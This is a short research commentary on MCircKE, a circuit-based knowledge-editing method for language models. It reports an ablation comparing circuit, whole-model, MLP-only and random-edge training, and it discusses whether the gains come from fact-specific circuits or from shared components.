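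MCircKE uses EAP-IG to find a circuit for the multi-step question. It then trains on the new fact alone, making only low-rank updates to the weight matrices in that circuit. This raised accuracy on multi-step questions to 50%, compared with 35% for the best previous method, which trains on extra multi-step examples. The lead over the best alternative was about 8 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, 3 in GPT-J and 7 in Qwen2.5-7B.

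To test whether the circuit mattered, the researchers also trained other parts of GPT-2 Large on 1,000 cases:

| Parts trained | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| All MLP blocks | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random edges | 26.4% | 15.1% |

The circuit's large lead over the whole model is good evidence that restricting the update helps. The poor result for MLP blocks suggests that a model needs changes elsewhere to use a new fact in a chain. This is compatible with the results of Guo and colleagues, who edited a few selected MLP layers and also found that this worked better than training every MLP block.

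It is less clear that the gain comes from finding the right circuit for the fact. The random set has as many edges as the circuit, but it may not contain similar components or the same number of trainable weights. Unlike ROME, MCircKE finds its circuit using the multi-step question that the researchers later use to test the edit. It trains only on the single new fact, but its choice of weights already reflects how the model will have to use that fact.

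More fundamentally, the circuit may not be specific to the fact. Zhao and colleagues' circuits for different facts overlap substantially, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that component circuits for unrelated tasks share many of the same MLP blocks. EAP-IG may have selected components that are useful to train for almost any edit. It would still be a good editing tool, but the gain would not show where the model stores Santos's citizenship.

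Researchers could test this by editing each fact through a circuit found for a different fact but with the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. If the edits worked as well, the gain would come from components that many facts share. If they worked much worse, especially when the other fact was also about citizenship, the original circuit would have to contain something specific to its fact. Retraining the edited model, as Guo and colleagues did, would help show whether the edit had replaced the old fact or only overridden it.
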